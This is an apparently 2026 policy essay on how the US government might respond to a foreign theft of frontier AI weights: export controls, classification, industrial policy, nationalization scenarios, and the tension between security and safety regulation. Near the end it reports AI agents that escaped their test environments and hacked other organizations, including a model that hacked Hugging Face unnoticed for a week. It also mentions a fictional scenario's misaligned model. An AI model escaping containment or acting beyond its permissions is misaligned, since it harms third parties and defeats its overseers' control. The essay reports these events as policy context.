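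The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring to check where exported chips have gone. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in a 2025 version. Periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement, but Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. More advanced mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

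The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies over restricting sales to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The administration would then have to impose American controls on those companies' foreign sales and on their servicing of restricted machines in China.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

Suppose the stolen model has one trillion parameters, which are the numbers it has learned, and each takes up one byte. The file is then about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. A single server can hold the whole model, with 128 GB left for the conversations it is processing.

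The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, and some developers store each parameter in two bytes for greater precision. Changing the assumed model size or the number of bytes per parameter changes the answer less than one might expect.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Servers with eight H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 1 |
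| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 2 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | 5 |
| 5 trillion | 2 | 10,000 GB | 9 |

The calculation assumes that all the weights must be held in the chips' own memory, which is normal for running a model at a useful speed. It also assumes that the thief has worked out the model's architecture and has software to run it. Neither is trivial, but a state that can steal the weights can probably manage both.

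It also assumes the thief can get the servers. A Chinese agency should be able to find eight H200s, or even 72. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Tracking rules for future exports would not affect chips already in China.

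A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad. The threshold in the November rule is about 750 chips, or more than 90 of these servers, so the company could run about 90 copies of the one-trillion-parameter model and stay under it, as long as it used no more than half of the data centre's computing power. WilmerHale notes that an older requirement already applied to Chinese companies that used more than that. Renting would also put the stolen weights on someone else's machines in a foreign country, which a careful intelligence service might not want to do.

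Serving the public takes far more hardware. If one server could handle 100 conversations at once, a round number used only for illustration, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. Chip controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether the thief can use it. They are more useful for keeping a Chinese company from taking American customers with an American model than for keeping a small team from using the model to find security flaws or design a weapon, because a few servers might be enough for that.

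The controls restrict training a successor more tightly. If the rented chips work with eight-bit numbers, 12 million units of processing performance equal 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, the 10^26 operations that defined an advanced model in the Diffusion Rule would take just over two years. Real training runs lose a lot of time to moving data, and at 40 percent of full speed the work would take more than five years, which is longer than any frontier developer would wait.

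But a thief can start from the stolen model, and adapting a finished model to a new purpose takes much less computing power than training it did. The thief can also use the model to write code and generate training data. The theft would therefore weaken the controls on training as well, although a thief who wanted to stay at the frontier for several generations would still need very large numbers of chips.

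### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Critics have long objected that export controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. Their best-known example is Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. If they are right, new controls after a theft would hurt American suppliers and, in the long run, remove the chokepoint the controls depend on.

Chinese models have kept improving under the controls. National Law Review's comparison of U.S. and Chinese AI models cites American government evaluators, who put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model that was about six months old. These results do not prove that China can make good chips, because Chinese developers have also used American chips that they bought, rented or smuggled, and American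 officials accuse several of the developers of distillation.

The evidence about chips suggests that China still depends on foreign suppliers. The licence records released in November show that Chinese companies still wanted American AI chips in large numbers. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the region, according to Eastland, and ASML expects to make about a fifth of this year's revenue in China. Buyers with adequate domestic chips would have had little reason to smuggle American ones or rent them in Malaysia. ASML's sales could also be evidence of growing self-sufficiency, though, because China is using imported machines to build up its own chip industry.

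Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance anyway. Beijing made domestic chips a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, seven years before Washington imposed broad controls on AI chips. FDD notes that Chinese investment in AI surged after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, so foreign pressure is not the only thing that drives investment. On this view, the controls affect how soon China reaches its goal, and the MATCH Act is meant to delay it further by restricting chipmaking machines.

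The reply is convincing about where the policy came from but less so about its pace. Chinese companies that would have bought Nvidia's chips have to consider domestic ones when they cannot rely on the supply, and American policy has been erratic. In April 2025 BIS required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In July the government let sales resume. Such reversals give buyers a reason to find another supplier without depriving them of chips for long. The controls have probably increased Chinese demand for domestic chips, but by late 2026 they had not made China independent of foreign ones.

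Controls on the models themselves could push away customers in friendly countries. After the June letter to Anthropic, French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that depended on them would suffer. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. In mid-2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, although most large companies buy their AI elsewhere.

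A theft would strengthen the self-reliance objection in one respect. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, and slower chips can do it if there are enough of them. A Chinese government with a stolen frontier model could run it on domestic chips at once, and its orders would give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed customer while they improved. Training the next frontier model on those chips would be much harder, so American controls would probably stay useful longest for limiting training.

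## Classification, industrial policy and government control of AI laboratories

After a theft, the government could go beyond export licences, which control where a model's weights may go. It could classify the weights to restrict who inside the United States may see them, or adopt an industrial policy that could give it a say in what the company builds next. These are the most far-reaching responses, and some have much stronger legal support than others.

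### Can officials classify weights that a company made itself?

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do.

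Frontier weights could probably meet every condition for classification under Executive Order 13526 except government ownership or control. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with investors' money, for their own customers. The order defines control narrowly, as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so a general power to regulate AI companies would not be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the system as protection for "government-held information."

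A president could remove the ownership condition by signing a new order, but this would have limited effect because classification works mostly by binding government employees and contractors, who promise secrecy in exchange for access. An engineer at a private laboratory who has never made that promise has no duty to keep the information secret, and the president would probably need Congress to impose one.

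The government holds copies of some models. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative carried the weights of its o3 model into Los Alamos in locked briefcases, because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. If the government trained such a copy further on secret data, officials could classify the result. They would have a much weaker case for classifying the original weights, since OpenAI was selling the public access to the same model.

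A classified model could also remain classified after a theft, because the order does not automatically declassify information that someone discloses without permission. A Chinese agency could then be running the stolen model while cleared American researchers were still forbidden to discuss it openly.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has no ownership requirement. If an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, as the office explains in the Federal Register (2025). This power extends to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives these figures:

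| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

For 2025, a video about patents, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors.

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, but the Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356, so the increase does not suggest that the government has become interested in private laboratories. Orders on private inventors are the most vulnerable in court because they stop a private person from speaking. The Federation of American Scientists calls them "constitutionally suspect."

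The act would hardly affect weights, because it applies only once someone files a patent application, and developers protect weight files as trade secrets instead of trying to patent them. An order could cover an application for a new training method, but a company could avoid the order by not filing.

### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 comes closest to what a government would want after a theft. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson of Princeton, explains that the Act classifies certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even if a student works it out alone from public sources. The attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to disclose it.

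The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the way he combined the information made the article dangerous. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

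Zhang and Henderson think an open model's weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear weapons information that users can retrieve. A closed model's developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer containing that information would be secret, rather than the weights. By this reasoning, a theft could change a closed model's legal status, because the thief can remove the filters. But the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at breaking into computers but contained no nuclear secrets.

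The *Progressive* case also shows that timing matters, because the injunction lost its purpose once the information was published elsewhere. A secrecy rule, like an export licence, could not recall stolen weights.

### What needs a statute and what a contract can do

To classify private weights in general, Congress would probably have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms from such a law, but probably not weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas to people. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as speech in a dispute over encryption software. That opinion is not binding, so the question remains open.

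Research papers would be much harder to classify than model weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. After a theft, the government could show that a foreign state wanted the technology, but it would still have to show what harm a particular paper would do. A law limited to the weights of the most capable models would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one covering the whole field.

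Such a law might also be expensive for the government. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property. If classification stopped a company from selling its best model, the company would have a serious claim for its losses.

Scientists can also keep secrets without being legally required to. Mark and Scher recall that Leo Szilard persuaded fellow physicists to withhold papers on nuclear fission before the United States had an atomic bomb project. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons, and after a theft they could agree to withhold more, although antitrust law might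 complicate that.

Contracts offer the government a quicker route. A company that wants classified work has to accept secure buildings, cleared staff and federal inspections, and its contract can also limit what it publishes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without federal approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the memorandum's main principles will become contract requirements.

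The part of the memorandum most relevant to a theft told agencies to offer "willing" companies threat intelligence, joint security exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Participation is voluntary, but a theft would make companies more willing to take part, and officials could expand the programme the same week without asking Congress.

Contracts bind only companies that sign them, but the government can punish those that refuse, as it did Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts what followed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation violated the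 First Amendment, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Anthropic still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The government also needed Claude even while punishing Anthropic, and the Pentagon used it in the Iran war after talks with the company broke down.

### Working in a closed laboratory

If Congress classified the weights of the most capable models, or every leading laboratory accepted equivalent terms by contract, the first problem would be staffing, because normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a company that required clearances for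 everyone with access to the weights would still lose many of its best people or have to keep them away from its best models.

Researchers would also have to use the weights in closed rooms, without their phones or an ordinary internet connection, and a government reviewer might have to approve papers before publication. The NSPM-11 memorandum calls for a plan to build advanced computing facilities with "high security requirements," so the government expects to need such places anyway. Working this way would probably slow researchers down, which people who favour secrecy to win a race tend to overlook.

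Outside evaluators might lose the most from classification. Groups such as METR, an American nonprofit, test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. If a model were classified, they would need clearances and a government sponsor to test it, and permission to publish the results. The public might then learn only that a model had passed, not which tests it took.

Some of this has begun, although no company's weights have been classified. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a classified process for measuring models' ability to attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it,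 and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor point out that developers may see little of the assessments and have few ways to challenge a designation.

By July, officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In October the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The answer would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes these controls as a step in the securitization of frontier AI, in which decisions about access are quietly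 removed from open political debate. This fits the Paris School's account of security better than the Copenhagen model, since officials built most of the system through procedure, with little public argument.

Government evaluators with security clearances can find dangers that METR can't, but unlike METR, they can't freely tell the public what they find. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear weapons knowledge. People without clearances could not do this properly because they are not allowed to know the right answers.

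### The tools of industrial policy

The US government owned the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories, but it does not own their equivalents in AI. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, report that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and that private companies own almost 94 percent of the American share. They expected four companies to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. To build its own frontier model, the government would have to buy, borrow or commandeer most of what it needed.

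Procurement is the mildest tool. The NSPM-11 memorandum gave security agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. Buying from several companies gives the government more leverage over each. After a theft, agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that did not meet a given security level, which would reward better protection without a new law.

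Industrial policy for AI also involves land, computing and power. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research, and 24 organizations had signed agreements to take part by the end of the year. The NSPM-11 memorandum added national security work to the mission. Commitments on electricity have so far been voluntary. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes a March 2026 pledge by seven technology companies to cover the power costs of their data centres.

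The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The same percentage of Anthropic would cost nearly $200 billion at the company's value when it went public. Intel was struggling and needed the money, so its case is weak evidence of how an AI developer with eager investors would respond to an offer.

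The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more coercive. It lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others, and the first Trump administration used it to make General Motors produce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders discussed using the act as leverage to make Nvidia reinstate Jensen Huang, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One official said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon denies the conversations took place. If they did, officials were already considering the act as leverage in a dispute that involved no war or proven theft.

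After a theft, a president could use the act to reserve computing power for security work or to speed up delivery of protective equipment, but it does not clearly let him take over a company. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Nationalization would therefore require a statute and compensation, and buying all of Anthropic would cost about as much as Congress appropriates in all its annual spending bills.

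The present administration says it does not want that kind of control. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of the Biden administration's AI policies among Trump's achievements. But The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a leader of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that refused to cooperate. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*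 objects that no specific statute or published threshold limits such pressure.

In the same interview, Michael was asked about a subject close to theft. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, a Korean account of the interview, reports that he mentioned a Saudi employee of OpenAI who had planted a listening device. Michael concluded that companies should be more vigilant. He did not call for more government control, even though he was a senior official who was ready to threaten the laboratories over cooperation. A listening device is much less serious than a stolen model, however, and he might answer differently after a theft.

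If theft did change officials' minds, subsidies would make little sense as a response, because the leading developers can already raise enormous sums. They have more trouble getting land, permits, background checks and intelligence about foreign spies. The most likely bargain is that the government provides these in exchange for earlier access to models and more say over how companies guard them.

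### Predictions of government control after a theft

Several writers expect the government to go much further. Their fictional scenarios are arguments about how officials would behave, not evidence of it, but they are useful because they describe what has to happen before government control becomes likely.

Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government AI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He argues that AI systems will soon automate AI research, that the results will decide military power, and that no startup can protect such a system from Chinese intelligence. He thinks officials who understand this will refuse to leave the technology in private hands. He imagines companies joining a national effort more or less voluntarily, in a relationship closer to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to an outright government purchase.

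In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. The company detects the transfer and tells the White House. The president hears a proposal to take over OpenBrain, but other advisers warn that this would ruin its progress, so he instead adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. He also orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer.

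In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that a later OpenBrain model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The public outcry leads the government to take more control by expanding its contract with the company and setting up a joint oversight committee. The theft, by contrast, stays secret and leads to tighter security. The scenario therefore offers little support for the idea that a *publicized* theft would lead to a government takeover.

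In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AI Manhattan Project without a theft to prompt it. Bartley quotes its aim of "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and to give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Despite its name, the project would mostly have paid private companies to continue their work.

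In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the US government will gain control of AI laboratories in steps rather than take full ownership. It will use oversight, security requirements, contracts and limits on who may invest in or work at a laboratory. Each step costs less than nationalization and can address a specific concern. This prediction has been the most accurate so far. The 2026 order on testing, the NSPM-11 memorandum and the restrictions on Anthropic all increased the government's influence without transferring ownership.

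| Work | Does it include a theft? | Does the public learn of the theft? | Form of government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Theft is a constant danger | Control does not depend on it | A joint national project |
| *AI 2027* | Yes, in February 2027 | No announcement | Security staff first, a joint committee later |
| US-China Commission | No | Does not arise | Federal money and priority ratings |
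| *Soft Nationalization* | Theft is one concern among several | Control does not depend on it | Gradual influence without ownership |

Public disclosure of the theft could help or hinder a government takeover of AI laboratories. Voters and legislators would demand a response, which would make a new statute easier to pass. But courts, shareholders and opponents of the president would also get involved, and they could resist a takeover that officials might otherwise have arranged quietly.

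### Objections to a national AI project

Gideon Futerman argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims to describe. He draws on securitization theory and Nathan Sears's research on past dangers to humanity to argue that if influential people insist a race with China is inevitable, officials will dismiss cooperation as naive and prepare to race, and China will respond in kind. Futerman also says that Aschenbrenner gives little argument against slowing down.

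One reply is that the essay's influence is hard to demonstrate. Washington had its own reasons to treat AI as a contest, and it restricted chip exports to China almost two years before the essay appeared. A theft would also be a real event rather than a story about the future. But a narrower form of Futerman's objection still holds, because a theft alone would not settle whether officials should race or slow down.

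Aschenbrenner's stronger reply is that a secure lead makes caution possible. A country can pause for several months to fix a dangerous model if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. This is a good argument for protecting weights before a theft. It is much weaker afterwards, because the lead has shrunk and racing to restore it would use up the time that was meant for caution.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a different objection. Supporters of a national race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. The paper argues that these same assumptions make the race self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose would have reason to attack first. Hurried developers might lose control of their own system. If they kept control, the few people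 who commanded it could escape democratic limits on their power.

Some researchers conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same. On this view, a national project to win the race could be irrational even for a government that cared only about American security.

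A theft would damage the trust that their solution requires. A president would struggle to convince Congress that the state that had just stolen an American model would keep a promise to hold back, and any agreement would need strong verification. They also argue against racing, not against government custody. Under government custody, officials could guard the weights, forbid hasty training runs and keep outside inspectors, though the commission's proposal included none of these measures.

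The danger to democracy exists under private ownership too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to such arguments by saying that every major technology prompts calls for central control, which it opposes. Neither case depends on a foreign theft. A publicized theft would strengthen Ackerman's case by making the companies look careless, but only if people believed the government could guard the weights better.

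The original Manhattan Project casts doubt on that belief. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed British security checks, worked at Los Alamos and gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Other Soviet sources worked there too. Meanwhile, most members of Congress had voted to fund the project without knowing what it was.

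## Whether security measures displace safety regulation

After a theft, the government could expand export licences, secrecy rules and its contracts without removing any safety rules. But some critics of the race with China expect security measures to displace safety regulation. Others think a theft would convince Congress that AI companies need binding rules.

### The displacement argument

Congress can pass only a few AI laws a year. After a theft, hearings would focus on the threat from China rather than the dangers of the model itself. A rule requiring American companies to test a model for three months would then seem to help China, and legislators would weaken it, drop it or never bring it to a vote.

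The first premise, that attention is limited, is only partly right. The main safety proposal of 2026 began as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up so that each committee could work on its own part. The Energy and Commerce Committee received the safety rules, while the Foreign Affairs Committee handles chip exports, so hearings on one need not delay hearings on the other. Time on the House floor is much scarcer. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Security and safety proposals therefore compete mainly for floor votes and for space in bills that are certain to pass, such as the defence act.

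*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, gives the fullest account of how politicians portray regulation as delay. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His evidence is mostly statements by politicians and companies. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025 by saying that America should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the White House called its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. In that case, a security argument helped remove a safety rule without any theft having occurred.

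Most of the article is about whether the sacrifice would work. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules cause serious delays, and if being first makes a country safer. He doubts all three:

- The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
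- Britain's financial regulator authorized companies 40 percent faster when they joined its supervised trial scheme, and the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.
- Rules on labelling synthetic media, screening DNA orders and liability are themselves defences against foreign propaganda and biological attack.

Abiri's evidence on delay is his weakest. Companies that a regulator accepts into a trial scheme are not typical, and drug reviews became faster partly because industry fees paid for more reviewers. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His evidence on America's lead is better, and a theft would support it, because a lead that a rival can quickly copy is hardly worth giving up years of oversight. But Abiri explains what a sensible government would decide, not what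 Congress would do, and legislators could just as easily conclude that America has lost ground and must speed up.

Even without a theft, Congress has already considered limiting AI regulation to compete with China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt to pass it through the defence act for 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, fear of China helped a president cancel his predecessor's order but was not enough to get a similar measure through both chambers.

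Voters would not be easy to persuade either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Weaker standards under the same name

Safety rules can also lose their force without anyone repealing them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) compares AI testing with the older engineering of nuclear plants and weapons. In those fields, public institutions first decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. For example, a safety function at the strictest of four common levels may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

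Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have replaced such limits with general tests of what a model can do and with promises to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe," which the companies neither define nor quantify. They think the supposed race with China is the excuse for this. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. The task force tested general capabilities instead of safety in a particular use, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation.

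This evidence mostly compares definitions, and it is hard to say how much of the change came from the race. Companies would probably have preferred looser standards anyway, and it is difficult to certify a general-purpose model with methods designed for one machine in one setting. The history that Khlaaf and West tell also counts against displacement, because rivalry with the Soviet Union evidently did not stop Americans from setting demanding limits on their own technology. During the nuclear arms race, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed the first formal methods for setting acceptable risk. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people.

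### A theft as an argument for safety rules

The opposing argument focuses on the company's failure to protect its model. The company had warned for years that its models could help someone build a weapon, and then had one stolen. Nobody outside the company could check its precautions beforehand. A legislator can therefore call for mandatory security standards, independent audits and a duty to report break-ins quickly, whoever the thief was.

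Gaps in existing law would help that legislator. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it counts stolen weights as a reportable safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign state could steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under that provision.

In response to another kind of failure, members of Congress have already cited national security as a reason to regulate American companies, which is the reverse of what the displacement argument predicts. In September 2026, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders about AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other organizations. They said these incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders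 to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing and selective reporting.

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that Trump had rejected new guardrails the day before the letter, saying that the government already had enough authority and that restrictions could benefit China. Speaker Mike Johnson objected for a different reason. In an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*, he said Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building the technology. A theft would strengthen Trump's argument about China but weaken Johnson's, because the developers he wanted to defer to would have just failed to protect a model.

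However, an American model was responsible for the hacking incidents, whereas in a theft the model would be the stolen property, so the obvious lesson would be about the company's security more than the model's behaviour. Congress could order better security, audit it and require companies to report break-ins without asking whether their models deceive users. A theft would therefore make a strong case for rules on security, security audits and incident reporting, but a weaker case for other safety rules.

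### Which rules fit a security framing

A theft would not affect all safety rules in the same way. The likely effects below are inferences from what each rule does.

| Safety rule | Likely effect of a security framing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Stronger | It stops the next thief |
| Tests for weapons and cyber capability | Survive, perhaps in secret | They show what the thief has gained |
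| Incident reporting | Survives, but perhaps only to government agencies | Public reports could reveal weaknesses |
| Public information about training and testing | Exposed | Companies can say that it helps rivals |
| Access for outside researchers | Exposed | Every extra user is a possible leak |
| Rules on bias and consumer harm | Exposed, mostly to neglect | No foreign enemy is involved |

The June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan supports some of these expectations. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to help develop a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).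 A legislator who wanted a bill limited to national security could leave out harmful action by the model itself because, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, it does not fit easily into a debate about foreign enemies.

The draft would also have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Trahan's office said the freeze would affect a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI content. But the draft expressly kept state laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and labour. Transparency rules were therefore more exposed than rules on bias or consumer harm, at least in this case.

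FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin defended the freeze by saying America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Fear of China thus helped justify removing some state rules, but the same bill would have added federal ones, requiring large developers to submit to independent audits every six months and report serious incidents.

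Public transparency still had supporters in both parties after the hacking incidents. The September letter also asked for action on the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for public reporting on training data and algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. After a theft, companies would probably object that such reports help the next thief. The objection has some merit for reports that describe how an algorithm works, but very little for reports of safety test results.

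By late November 2026 the United States had a national policy on screening nucleic acid orders, as the newsletter thezvi noted, although Abiri had feared that deregulation would remove this safeguard. Screening makes it harder to order the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen, so people worried about terrorists or foreign states have as much reason to support it as people worried about AI.

Keeping weapons and cyber tests would do little to reassure Khlaaf and West, who consider these general capability tests a poor substitute for showing that a particular system is safe to use. They also warn that military classification makes independent scrutiny harder.

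### The renamed safety institutes

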